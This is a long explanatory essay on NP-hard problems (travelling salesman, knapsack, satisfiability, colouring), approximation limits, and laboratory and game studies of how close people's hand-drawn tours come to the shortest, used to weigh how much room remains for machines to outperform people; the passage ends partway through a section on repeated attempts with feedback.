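# Human performance on NP-hard problems and the room it leaves for superhuman performance

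## Hard problems, heuristics and the question of room above people

An NP-hard problem is, roughly, one for which nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer in a reasonable time once the problem grows large. Many ordinary planning tasks are NP-hard, such as ordering the stops on a delivery round or packing a suitcase under a weight limit. People handle these tasks every day and often do well; volunteers who see a map of cities can draw a short round trip in seconds. Researchers have measured how good such answers are, which bears on how far a machine could outperform people. The closer people already come to the best possible answer, the less room a machine has to improve on them.

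### Four problems

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city in a set once. Each particular map of cities is an instance of the problem. When the cities are points on a plane and distances are straight lines, the problem is Euclidean. For example, four cities at the corners of a 3 km by 4 km rectangle have only three possible round trips. The one along the edges is 14 km long, and the other two, which cut across both diagonals, are 16 km and 18 km.

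In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to choose the most valuable selection that fits in a bag of fixed capacity. Suppose the bag holds 10 kg and there are three items, one weighing 6 kg and worth £66 and two weighing 5 kg and worth £50 each. The 6 kg item has the highest value per kilogram, but packing it leaves too little room for either of the others, so the total is £66. Packing the two 5 kg items instead gives £100.

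An instance of satisfiability is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, and the question is whether some assignment meets all of them. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, gives an instance with three variables: at least one of x, y and z is true, at least one is false, x equals y, and y equals z. No assignment works, because the last two conditions make all three variables equal. Without the condition that y equals z, the instance has a solution, with x and y true and z false.

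Graph colouring starts from a set of points with lines between some of them. The task is to colour the points, using a fixed number of colours or as few as possible, so that no two joined points share a colour. Five points in a ring need three colours, because two colours would have to alternate, and with an odd number of points the last would match the first. Exam timetabling has the same structure, with exams as points, time slots as colours, and a line between any two exams that share a student.

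### Counting the possible answers

To count the round trips through n cities, fix a starting city. There are n − 1 choices for the next stop, n − 2 for the one after that, and so on, which makes (n − 1)! orders, where the exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to n − 1. Each trip appears twice in this count, once in each direction, so the number of different tours is

(n − 1)!/2.

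Ten cities give 181,440 tours, and 24 cities give about 1.3 × 10²². A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need less than a thousandth of a second for ten cities and about 400,000 years for 24. The LessWrong post *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI* gives a higher count for ten destinations, over 3 million routes. That figure is 10!, which counts every loop twenty times, once for each starting point and direction. Knapsack has 2ⁿ selections for n items, and satisfiability 2ⁿ assignments for n variables. These numbers grow more slowly than the number of tours, but sixty items would still take the same computer 36 years.

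A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy. Two hundred books can stand on a shelf in about 8 × 10³⁷⁴ orders, yet a simple sorting procedure alphabetises them in fewer than 2,000 comparisons, because a well-chosen comparison rules out about half of the remaining orders.

For the TSP, the known shortcuts are weaker. In 1962 Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp proposed a method that builds the answer up from smaller sets of cities. For each set, and each city where a path through that set could end, the method keeps only the shortest such path. For n cities, the number of steps grows roughly as n² × 2ⁿ. An ordinary computer can manage the roughly 10 billion steps needed for 24 cities, but each additional city more than doubles the work.

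### What NP-hardness means

Computer scientists draw the line between fast and slow methods at polynomial time. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. Exponential growth, as in 2ⁿ, eventually overtakes every such power. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this map have a tour of at most 15 km?" belongs to NP, since anyone who has such a tour can prove it by adding up the distances.

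A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is NP-complete. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete. Karp (1972), in *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems*, then showed how to translate between satisfiability and many classic routing, packing and assignment problems, so that either all of them have polynomial-time methods or none does. The yes-or-no versions of all four problems above are NP-complete.

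Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) that it was now the biggest open problem in mathematics and that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published a day later, covered the newly announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the earlier claims about the Navier–Stokes equations, but reported no such news on P versus NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. Fortnow added that the formal answer might not match what is possible in practice, because P could equal NP through a method too slow for anyone to use, or P could differ from NP while existing programs cope well with the instances people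 care about.

### Deciding, optimising and approximating

The definitions of P and NP cover yes-or-no questions, called decision problems, such as whether a tour of at most a given length exists. A driver with a list of stops wants the shortest tour, which is an optimisation problem. Aaronson explains that a fast method for the decision problem could also be used for the optimisation problem, because one can find the best length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. If that length is a whole number between 1 and 1,000, ten questions are enough, the first about 500 and the second about 250 or 750.

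A tour of 14 km proves that the map has a tour of 15 km or less, but the tour alone does not prove that 14 km is the shortest possible length. A person can therefore draw the shortest tour without being able to tell that it is the shortest.

Approximation methods look for a tour close to the shortest, and some come with a proven limit on how far off they can be. A heuristic usually gives a good answer quickly but doesn't guarantee the best one. One of the oldest heuristics for the TSP is to always go to the nearest city not yet visited. For example, four towns lie on a straight road, with home at kilometre 0 and the others 1 km east, 5 km east and 2 km west. The rule leads first to the town 1 km east, then to the western town, then to the far eastern one and home, a total of 16 km. Driving to one end of the road, then to the other, and then home takes 14 km.

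### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness is a property of a whole problem. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method solves every instance exactly, but this doesn't determine how much work a particular instance takes. A traveling salesman problem with ten thousand cities on a circle is trivial because the best tour follows the circle. A knapsack instance is trivial if everything fits in the bag. Researchers therefore distinguish an instance's size from its hardness, meaning the amount of computation needed to solve it.

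Computers have solved some individual instances from real maps exactly, including very large ones. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that mathematicians found the shortest hiking tour of 383 Korean mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer. Between December 2024 and March 2025, a computation at Roskilde University and the University of Waterloo found a walking tour of 81,998 South Korean bars and proved that no other order would save even one second of the estimated walking time. It is the largest road-map instance that anyone has solved exactly. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* records the 2006 solution of a slightly larger instance, which came from a microchip design.

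The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* lists four earlier road-map tours, with the computing time converted to years on a single processor core:

| Stops | Year solved | Computing time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 231 years | 10 months |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 250 years | 18 months |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 97 years | 6 months |
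| 40,426 Japanese stores | 2024 | 43 years | 2 months |

The Dutch tour has over 8,000 more stops than the British one and took less than half the computing time. Better methods may explain some of the difference, since the team learned from each computation, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size on difficulty. It does show that the number of possible tours is a poor guide to the computing time needed. Fortnow writes in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* that the number of possible tours of the British pubs is roughly a 3 followed by 211,761 zeros.

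Researchers do not fully understand why heuristics do so well on practical instances. Karp (2010), in a new introduction to *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, recalls trying in the mid-1970s to explain their success by analysing simple heuristics on random instances. The analysis succeeded mathematically, but he could not show that random instances resemble the ones that arise in practice, and he still called the success of many heuristics a mystery. Aaronson suspects that a selection effect makes hard problems look more manageable than they are, because people don't attempt the searches that seem hopeless. Cryptographers, however, deliberately try to create instances that no heuristic can solve.

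### Measuring a good answer

The usual score for an answer is its optimality gap, which is how far it falls short of the best possible one, as a percentage of the best. For a tour of length L on a map whose shortest tour has length L*, the gap is

100 × (L − L*) / L*.

A tour of 108 km on a map whose best tour is 100 km has a gap of 8 per cent. When a higher value is better, the gap is the shortfall from the best, so the traveller who packed £66 worth of goods when £100 was possible has a gap of 34 per cent. On very large instances nobody knows the best answer, so researchers prove a limit that no answer can beat and measure the gap from that. Fortnow describes one such case, a tour of more than two million stars that is 28,884,456 parsecs long and within 683 parsecs of the shortest. Its gap is at most about 0.002 per cent.

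A person and a machine can be compared on five measures. One is the gap, which measures how close each comes to the best answer. The others are how often each finds the best answer, how long each takes, the largest instance each can handle to a given standard, and how often each wins when they compete directly.

These measures can disagree about the same contest. Suppose a person and a program each draw a tour on ten maps of 20 cities, and the shortest tour on every map is 100 km. The person finds the shortest tour on six maps and draws one of 105 km on each of the other four. The program draws a tour of 101 km every time. With invented figures for time and size added, the comparison looks like this:

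| Measure | Person | Program | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimality gap | 2% | 1% | Program |
| Maps on which it found the best tour | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Person |
| Time per map | 40 seconds | 0.01 seconds | Program |
| Largest map within 5% of the best in one minute | 60 cities | 100,000 cities | Program |
| Maps on which its tour was the shorter | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Person |

Headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the best attainable performance, therefore depends on the measure. If this person were the best in the world, the headroom on the first row would be 2 percentage points, the most any machine could gain. The fourth row has no such limit, because a faster computer or a better program can always handle a larger map.

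### Two views of the room above people

There are two competing views of this headroom. Proponents of both accept that people and machines will probably remain unable to solve the hardest large instances exactly, but they disagree about how much that matters.

On the shared-limit view, machines can gain little over people because both rely on heuristics and face the same exponential growth in work. If each city added to a travelling salesman problem doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster than its rival can handle only about ten more cities in the same time. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that hard problems will limit a superintelligent machine much as they limit people. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, accepts that a machine's heuristics may be better than human ones but holds that the complexity of the search stays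 the same.

On the headroom view, better heuristics and more computation leave machines large room to outperform people, even if exact solutions stay out of reach. The relevant comparison is between the answers each can reach on the instances that actually come up, and the definition of NP-hardness does not imply that human heuristics are close to the best possible. Aaronson writes that, to outdo people, machines would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" through evolution. The pseudonymous writer Gwern adds in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* that two solvers can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ enormously in speed, available hardware and the size of problem they can handle.

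## What complexity theory says about the limits people and machines share

Complexity theorists classify problems without regard to who or what is solving them, and the shared-limit view is based on this. Adams, in an essay on an investment firm's website, stresses that the classification covers every possible method, however clever its inventor, and every machine that works on the same principles as present computers. Adams concludes that people and machines share a limit, but does not estimate how close people already come to it.

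In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam makes a related argument about machines that design better machines. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, and that successor could manage only a further 19 per cent. Each improvement factor is the square root of the one before (2, 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on), so no successor could be more than twice as intelligent as the first machine.

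*Complexity no Bar to AI* fills in the steps that such arguments leave out. Gwern's reconstruction runs roughly as follows. Most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small instances of them. The best agent therefore handles instances only slightly larger than its rivals can, earns only slightly more, and changes little in the long run. As an argument about headroom, this needs four premises:

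- The instances that come up are about as hard as the worst case.
- No efficient exact method exists.
- People's answers are already close to the best that any efficient method could find.
- A better solver has nothing else to gain, for instance from speed or from small improvements.

### Worst cases and the instances that come up

NP-hardness does not make every instance of a problem hard, and neither do stronger results such as undecidability. Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop, but Zhang (2026) points out in *What AI Cannot Solve* that individual cases can still be solvable.

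Everyday examples of NP-hard problems are often too small to be hard. The LessWrong post *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI* describes a three-hour route for eight errands around town and claims that finding out whether a better one exists takes exponential time. Eight errands and a home address allow 20,160 different round trips, which a phone can check in a moment. The post also mentions 15 stops, which have more than a trillion possible orders. With a home address added, the Bellman–Held–Karp method solves that problem in about 17 million steps, which takes a computer well under a second.

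Some very large instances are manageable too. Gwern cites a planning program that showed that no plan of the required length existed for an airport-traffic benchmark with 1.12 million true-or-false variables and 108 million conditions. Experimenters have measured how hard individual instances of knapsack and satisfiability puzzles are.

Cryptography is a better example for the shared-limit view, because cryptographers choose their instances to be hard. Adams uses cryptography as the model for containing AI and wrote in April 2026 that serious people were mostly not worried about strong AI defeating it. However, cryptography rests on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. RSA, for example, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard, and an attacker faces randomly generated keys rather than the hardest possible ones. Even if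 P ≠ NP, a better factoring method could break RSA.

Attack methods have improved since April. As Zhang notes, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that AI had helped to strengthen attacks on HAWK, a candidate scheme for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack compromised a system in use. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that in December the US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to stronger encryption, after AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Government agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) likewise reported no public evidence of a practical break. The gains came from methods that human cryptographers had not found, and the underlying problems are as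 hard as before.

### Whether an efficient exact method exists

This premise is probably true, although nobody has proved it. Two results from November 2026 show that such limits can be proved, and in one of them a machine reached a limit that people had not.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute the permanent, take every way of picking one number from each row and column, multiply the picked numbers together, and add up all the products. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the terms, and there are fast methods for it. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that for an n × n table the permanent needs at least about

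2^((log n)^(4/3))

additions and multiplications, up to a constant factor in the exponent. That is more than any polynomial. It is also far less than the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best known method, as Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, so a large gap remains between what anyone can do and what anyone has ruled out.

The other result is about multiplying two n × n matrices, which is not an NP-hard problem. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and by 2024 people had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method can go lower. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The best method people had found was therefore short of the limit, and a machine reached it. For matrices with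 a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 9/4 cuts the work about fivefold, ignoring constant factors.

If P and NP differ, no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and this limit very probably applies to people as well. Aaronson describes a widely held thesis that any reasonable model of digital computation can simulate any other with at most a polynomial increase in time and memory. If a computer can simulate a brain in this way, then simulating a person who could quickly solve every instance of an NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for it. Quantum computers may be an exception to the thesis, but few researchers expect them to solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, considered many other physical processes, from soap bubbles to time travel, and did not believe that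 any of them would do so either. The shared-limit view is right on this point, but a limit that applies to both people and machines gives no information about the gap between their performance.

### What a faster machine gains

Suppose the number of steps grows as 2ⁿ, and a machine becomes S times faster. In the same time it can now handle size n + log₂ S. A million is about 2²⁰, so a million-fold speed-up adds about 20 to n. If the number of steps grows in proportion to n instead, the same speed-up multiplies n by a million. For a solver that could previously handle size 50, the new limits are:

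| Steps grow as | Size after a million-fold speed-up |
|---|---|
| n | 50 million |
| n² | 50,000 |
| n³ | 5,000 |
| 2ⁿ | about 70 |
| 1.1ⁿ | about 195 |
| 1.0000001ⁿ | about 138 million |
| n¹⁰⁰⁰ | 50 |

The last two rows use growth rates from Aaronson's answer to the objection that polynomial time is a poor definition of "fast". The first is exponential and the second polynomial, yet an algorithm with the exponential rate would be far more useful. Aaronson replies that such cases are rare. Most problems in P that people care about take linear, quadratic or cubic time, and most of the others seem to need a number of steps that grows as cⁿ, with c well above 1.

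The 2ⁿ row is the strongest arithmetic support for the view that people and machines share a limit, and it applies when the solver must be exact on every instance. With the Bellman–Held–Karp method, a machine that can find the shortest tour of 24 cities could handle 42 if it were a million times faster. Researchers have found the shortest tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, and most of the difference comes from better methods. These methods exploit the structure of real maps, but they are still not guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

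The n row applies to many tour heuristics. Once a program has sorted the cities by location, it can build a reasonable tour in time roughly proportional to their number. A person who draws a good tour of 20 cities and a heuristic that draws an equally good one of 20 million both fall short of an exact solution, but only the heuristic can plan routes for a national postal service. Looking only at the number of possible tours can hide this difference.

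The LessWrong post extends the exponential argument from problem size to solution quality. A decent answer may come quickly, but each further improvement can multiply the work required, and a user can double the computing budget only a limited number of times. Whether this is true depends on the problem.

### How closely efficient methods can approximate

All NP-complete problems are equivalent when solved exactly, but they differ greatly in how close to the best answer a polynomial-time method can be guaranteed to get. Aaronson notes that for many of them, no such method can guarantee even a reasonable approximation unless P = NP. The barriers below all depend on P ≠ NP, so a proof that P = NP would remove them.

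Knapsack is one of the easier NP-hard problems to approximate. Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim showed in 1975 that a program can get as close to the best value as anyone likes with a moderate amount of computation. One version rounds the values and then solves the rounded problem exactly. Suppose there are 100 items, each light enough to fit in the bag alone, and the most valuable is worth £1,000. Rounding every value down to a multiple of 10p loses at most £10 in total. The best selection is worth at least £1,000, so the loss is at most 1 per cent. The program then goes through the items one by one and records the lightest way to reach each possible total value. There are at most a million totals, so this takes about 100 million steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections. Cutting the permitted loss to 0.1 per cent takes ten times as many steps, so the work grows far more slowly than exponentially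 as the standard rises.

For the Euclidean TSP, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found approximation schemes in 1996. Arora's method cuts the map into squares within squares and lets the tour cross each border only a few times, at marked points. If the program shifts the grid at random, this restriction lengthens the best tour only slightly on average. It also leaves few enough possibilities for the program to work out the best partial routes in the small squares and join them into larger ones. To get within a fraction 1/c of the shortest tour, the method takes about

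n × (log n)^(O(c))

steps, where O(c) means at most a constant times c. The time grows only a little faster than n for any fixed standard, but halving the gap roughly squares the second factor. At a gap of 1 per cent, c is 100, and the method is too slow to be useful. Working programs rely on heuristics without such a guarantee and often do much better. By 2007 one tour of 1,904,711 cities was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest, as Gwern reports.

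The TSP is harder to approximate when the cities need not lie on a plane. If going through a third city is never shorter than going directly, a 1976 method by Nicos Christofides guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest. Marek Karpinski, Michael Lampis and Richard Schmied showed in 2013 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour less than 123/122 times the shortest in this case.

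If the distances can be any positive numbers, no constant factor is possible, as Sartaj Sahni and Teofilo Gonzalez proved in 1976. Suppose roads join some pairs of 100 towns, and we ask whether a round trip can visit every town once using only roads. This question is NP-complete. Suppose also that the distance between two towns is 1 km if a road joins them and 1,000 km if not. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour is 100 km. If it doesn't, every tour includes at least one 1,000 km leg and is at least 1,099 km long. A method that always found a tour at most ten times as long as the shortest would return one of at most 1,000 km if the round trip exists and a longer one if it doesn't, so it would answer the NP-complete question. Setting the distance between towns without a shared road higher than 1,000 km rules out larger constants in the same way.

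In MAX-3SAT, each condition names three different variables and a required value, true or false, for each. A condition is met if at least one of its variables has the required value, and the task is to meet as many conditions as possible. If someone sets every variable by tossing a coin, a given condition fails only when all three of its variables have the wrong value, which has a probability of 1/8. With 800 conditions, this method meets 700 on average, and a simple program can always meet at least that many without relying on chance. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee meeting any fixed fraction of the conditions above 7/8, even when all of them can be met at once. A person with a coin therefore matches, on average, the best guarantee that any efficient machine could offer. The theorem covers only the worst instances, so a modern program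 would still do far better than that person on most practical ones.

Vertex cover has a sharp barrier of a different size. One version asks for the fewest cameras, placed at junctions, that give every street a camera at one or both ends. A simple method picks any street without a camera, puts one at each end, and repeats. No two of the picked streets share a junction, so any solution needs at least one camera for each of them, and the method uses at most twice the minimum. Subhash Khot and Oded Regev showed that, if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, no efficient method can guarantee a constant factor below 2. The conjecture states that a certain approximation task is NP-hard. A proof appeared in 2026, as Gasarch (2026) recounts in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, so the limit now depends only on P ≠ NP.

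Clique and graph colouring are among the hardest problems to approximate. The clique problem is to find the largest set of points that are all joined to one another, like a group of people who all know each other. On n points, choosing a single point gives a clique within a factor of n of the largest. In colouring, giving every point its own colour is also within a factor of n of the best. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method for either problem can guarantee a factor of n^(1 − ε), for any fixed ε above zero. Earlier proofs by Håstad, and by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian, needed a slightly stronger assumption about randomised methods. With ε = 0.1 and a million points, the factor is about 250,000, although the theorem is about how the factor grows with n and doesn't rule out a better guarantee at any single size.

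| Problem | What an efficient method can guarantee | What is impossible unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Any gap above zero, at moderate cost | An exact answer every time |
| Euclidean TSP | Any gap above zero, at steeply rising cost | An exact answer every time |
| TSP where detours never save distance | 1.5 times the shortest | A factor below 123/122 |
| Vertex cover | Twice the smallest | A constant factor below 2 |
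| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 of the conditions | Any fixed fraction above 7/8 |
| Clique and colouring | Little better than a trivial answer | A factor of n^(1 − ε) |
| TSP with arbitrary distances | No constant factor | Any constant factor |

### Good tours on a plane as evidence

The third premise, that people are already near the best, rests largely on experiments in which volunteers draw tours through points on a plane. The Euclidean TSP is among the easiest NP-hard problems to approximate, so a small gap between their tours and the shortest ones is weak evidence that people handle hard problems well in general. Efficient methods can come arbitrarily close to the shortest tour for any set of points on a plane, but none can come arbitrarily close to the largest clique in every graph unless P = NP.

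Skill at approximating one NP-complete problem does not necessarily carry over to another, even though each can be translated into the other. Suppose a town has 1,000 junctions, and covering every street takes at least 490 cameras placed at junctions. The other 510 junctions then form the largest set in which no two are joined by a street. A planner who uses 980 cameras has used only twice the minimum. But that plan leaves just 20 junctions free, and the largest such set is more than 25 times that size. This second problem becomes the clique problem if joined pairs of junctions are treated as unjoined and unjoined pairs as joined.

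The inapproximability theorems allow large differences between solvers on these other problems. Two fast solvers could find cliques of 10 and 1,000 points in the same network without contradicting any of the results above. The theorems don't show that machines perform well, or that people perform badly, since the instances people meet may be easy. How close people come to the best solution has to be measured separately for each problem. On plane maps, the measured human gap also limits how much shorter a machine's tours could be than people's.

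### Gains from speed, small improvements and changed problems

Even where people's answers are close to the best possible, a small improvement by a machine can be valuable. Gwern points out that a shipping company's profit may be only a few per cent of revenue, so removing the last 1 or 2 per cent of inefficiency from its routes would matter a great deal. For a firm with revenue of £100 million, transport costs of £60 million and a profit of £3 million, cutting transport costs by 1 per cent saves £600,000 and raises profit by a fifth. Competitors could erode this advantage by copying the method, but the method would still save fuel.

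A solver can also change the problem. Gwern's examples include laser sensors that make up for a self-driving car's weaker vision, and floor markings that tell a warehouse robot where it is. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that a language model can recognise a packing problem and call a specialised program instead of reasoning through it in words. The post's author mostly agreed with Gwern and called complexity "a soft limit in some circumstances".

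Arguments about self-improvement depend on this premise too. Naam's calculation assumes that difficulty grows as a square, which is polynomial, so NP-hardness plays no part in it. Gwern objects that it also holds the computing budget fixed. If each gain takes more computation than the last, a machine with more hardware can keep improving for longer, and it may still end up far above people. Naam cites Intel as evidence on the other side. Tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores worked on designing better processors, and the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. That is evidence against a sudden runaway, but repeated doubling at a constant rate still produces a very large gain.

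CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, made a related argument from chess in a January 2018 blog post. Computer chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and the quality of the algorithms grew exponentially. By this argument, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than a straight line if designing machines has similar diminishing returns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) objects that chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. The same record therefore shows steady progress in rating points and exponential progress in odds, and complexity theory doesn't determine which is the right measure of ability.

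## Laboratory tests of how well and how fast people draw short tours

Most of the evidence that people come close to the best answer to an NP-hard problem comes from one kind of experiment. A volunteer sees a set of dots on paper or on a screen and joins them into a loop. The experimenter times the drawing and compares the loop's length with that of the shortest possible loop, which a computer can find or closely estimate for sets of this size. Nearly all of these experiments use straight-line distances.

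### From 10 cities to 120

In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod published two experiments, one with maps of 10 cities and one with maps of 20. Their volunteers' tours were close to the best known ones and, on average, shorter than 99.9 per cent of random tours. That standard is less demanding than it sounds, because the best 0.1 per cent includes about 180 tours on a 10-city map and about 60 trillion on a 20-city map. Later researchers usually report the optimality gap, which is more informative. MacGregor and Ormerod also argued that a map's difficulty depends on how many cities lie inside the convex hull (the shape of a rubber band stretched round all the points), which started a long debate about people's strategies.

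In 2000, Graham, Joshi and Pizlo also timed six people solving maps of 6 to 30 cities. The six seemed to spend about the same time per city whatever the size of the map. *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, by Dry, Lee and colleagues, gives several reasons for caution. Three of the six were the 2000 study's own researchers, who worked to a deadline, while the other three could take as long as they needed. The six had different amounts of practice, and the researchers did not describe the maps well enough to show whether they were typical.

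Early work also suggested that seeing a good tour is an innate ability in which people hardly differ. Vickers, Butavicius and colleagues (2001) tested such claims in two further experiments. *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Combinatorial Problems* (Yi, Steyvers and colleagues, 2012) reports that early results on individual differences conflicted until 2008, when researchers from both sides agreed that people differ in skill, at least on maps that are hard enough. These differences matter for headroom because it is measured from the best human performance rather than the average. Yi and colleagues also report that volunteers whom Vickers's team asked for an attractive loop drew paths similar to those of volunteers trying to draw a short one.

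The 2006 experiment by Dry and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes, from 10 to 120 cities. Forty people each solved 12 maps, one for each size in steps of 10. For every size, the researchers generated 10,000 random maps and chose 20 that were typical in the number of cities on the convex hull and in how often lines between cities would cross. Participants drew links with a mouse in any order, could undo them, and had no time limit. After each map, they saw how much longer their tour was than the estimated shortest one.

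The average time in seconds for n cities was close to

1.71n + 6.3.

This gives about 23 seconds for 10 cities and three and a half minutes for 120. The researchers compared this linear growth with five other growth rates. The data favoured the straight line over n ln n by a factor of only 1.13, too little to choose between them, but over n² by a factor of more than a billion. The other three, n² ln n, n³ and n³ ln n, did even worse.

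Part of this time is spent moving the mouse, which was measured by having five other people trace finished tours of average length as fast as they could. Subtracting their times leaves an estimate of about 1.07 seconds of thinking per city plus a fixed 2.2 seconds, or about 130 of the 212 seconds at 120 cities. For thinking time, n ln n fitted slightly better than a straight line, again by too little to matter, and n² was about 2,400 times less likely than n ln n. The subtraction assumes that people do not plan while they draw, so it may underestimate thinking time. A repeat with 70 new participants and three maps of each size produced the same pattern.

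The average gap rose with the number of cities and levelled off near 11 per cent once there were more than 70. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the researchers estimated the shortest tours with simulated annealing, a randomized search that can miss the shortest tour. If people's mistakes are local, the percentage should stay roughly constant, since doubling the number of cities on a similar but larger map roughly doubles both the number of small detours and the length of the tour.

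### What linear time proves

People must ignore almost all of the possible tours, because the time they take grows almost linearly with the number of cities. Going from 10 cities to 20 multiplies the number of possible tours by about 335 billion, while the fitted time rises only from 23 seconds to 41. Someone who could check every 10-city tour in 23 seconds would need about 250,000 years to check every 20-city tour. Even the faster Bellman–Held–Karp method would need about 4,000 times as many steps for 20 cities as for 10.

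Anyone can join dots in an arbitrary order in linear time, but the tour will usually be very long. The near-linear time is important because the gap also stayed near 11 per cent, though this was shown only for up to 120 cities. At that size the dots fit in a square 14 cm wide, and a person can see all of them at once. With thousands of cities, people would have to work on one part of the map at a time and remember how the parts connect. These experiments cannot show whether their tours would get worse.

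The time needed for much larger maps is also uncertain. The straight line and the n ln n curve are nearly indistinguishable up to 120 cities, but for the tour of 81,998 South Korean bars, the line predicts 39 hours of drawing and the curve predicts 92.

Linear time also doesn't mean that the brain does little computation. Dry and colleagues point out that the visual system probably groups nearby dots all at once, in under a second, before the person starts to link them one by one. The measured time is therefore mostly the time spent linking. Many computer heuristics have the same growth rate, so it isn't a human advantage.

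### Twenty million tours

*Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far. Between May and September 2023, people drew tours in a game inside WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. They started from a marked city and tapped the others one after another. The resulting data set, tsp150k, contains 20,786,680 tours by 1,107 people on 150,000 maps, with 30,000 maps of each of five sizes. Each map has between 92 and 207 tours, with an average of 139.

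| Cities | Average gap | Gap of the best tour by any player | Average time | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2% | under 0.05% | 3.5 s | 20 s |
| 12 | 7.2% | under 0.05% | 4.3 s | 24 s |
| 15 | 8.4% | under 0.05% | 5.3 s | 30 s |
| 19 | 9.8% | 0.1% | 6.7 s | 38 s |
| 24 | 11.0% | 0.3% | 8.7 s | 48 s |

Time again grew roughly linearly, by a little under 0.4 seconds per additional city. Players spent much longer on their first move than on any later one, which suggests that they planned most of the route before drawing it. The share of players who drew the shortest tour fell to almost zero at 24 cities.

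The players behind these gaps worked quickly and for little reward. They earned one credit for each block of 40 tours they completed, however long the tours were. Each week the 300 or so players with the most credits received 25 yuan (about £3), and two of the top 200 won 500 yuan in a lottery. Players who wanted the money therefore did best by hurrying, and on average players used less than a fifth of the time allowed. They also never learned how long their tours were, so they had little chance to correct bad habits, even though the average player contributed almost 19,000 tours. With more care and feedback, the same people would probably have done better.

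The researchers also dropped every block that contained an unfinished tour, so running out of time on one map could remove 39 completed tours. Of the 1,232 people who took part, 125 do not appear in the final data. These exclusions may have removed careful players as well as careless ones. In the experiment by Dry and colleagues, the fitted time for 10 cities is 23 seconds, longer than the game's 20-second limit, although dragging a mouse is slower than tapping a screen. The published figures do not show whether the missing tours would raise or lower the average gap.

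Each figure in the column for the best tours is an average over the best of about 139 attempts on every map, usually by different people. Even if only one attempt in 50 found the shortest possible tour, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one of 139 independent attempts did. The figures therefore show that people can find the shortest tour on small maps, but not that any one player could do so reliably. The low average for the best tours also depends on a computer that measures all the attempts and picks the shortest.

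### Repeated attempts with feedback

*People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space* (Acuña and Parada, 2010) describes a two-week "Traveling Salesman Championship" in Chile for 68 undergraduates in a computing department, with prizes for the top three. Players could try each of 28 maps as often as they liked, and after every attempt the game showed how far their tour was from the shortest. To unlock the next map, they needed a tour at most 5 per cent longer than the shortest.

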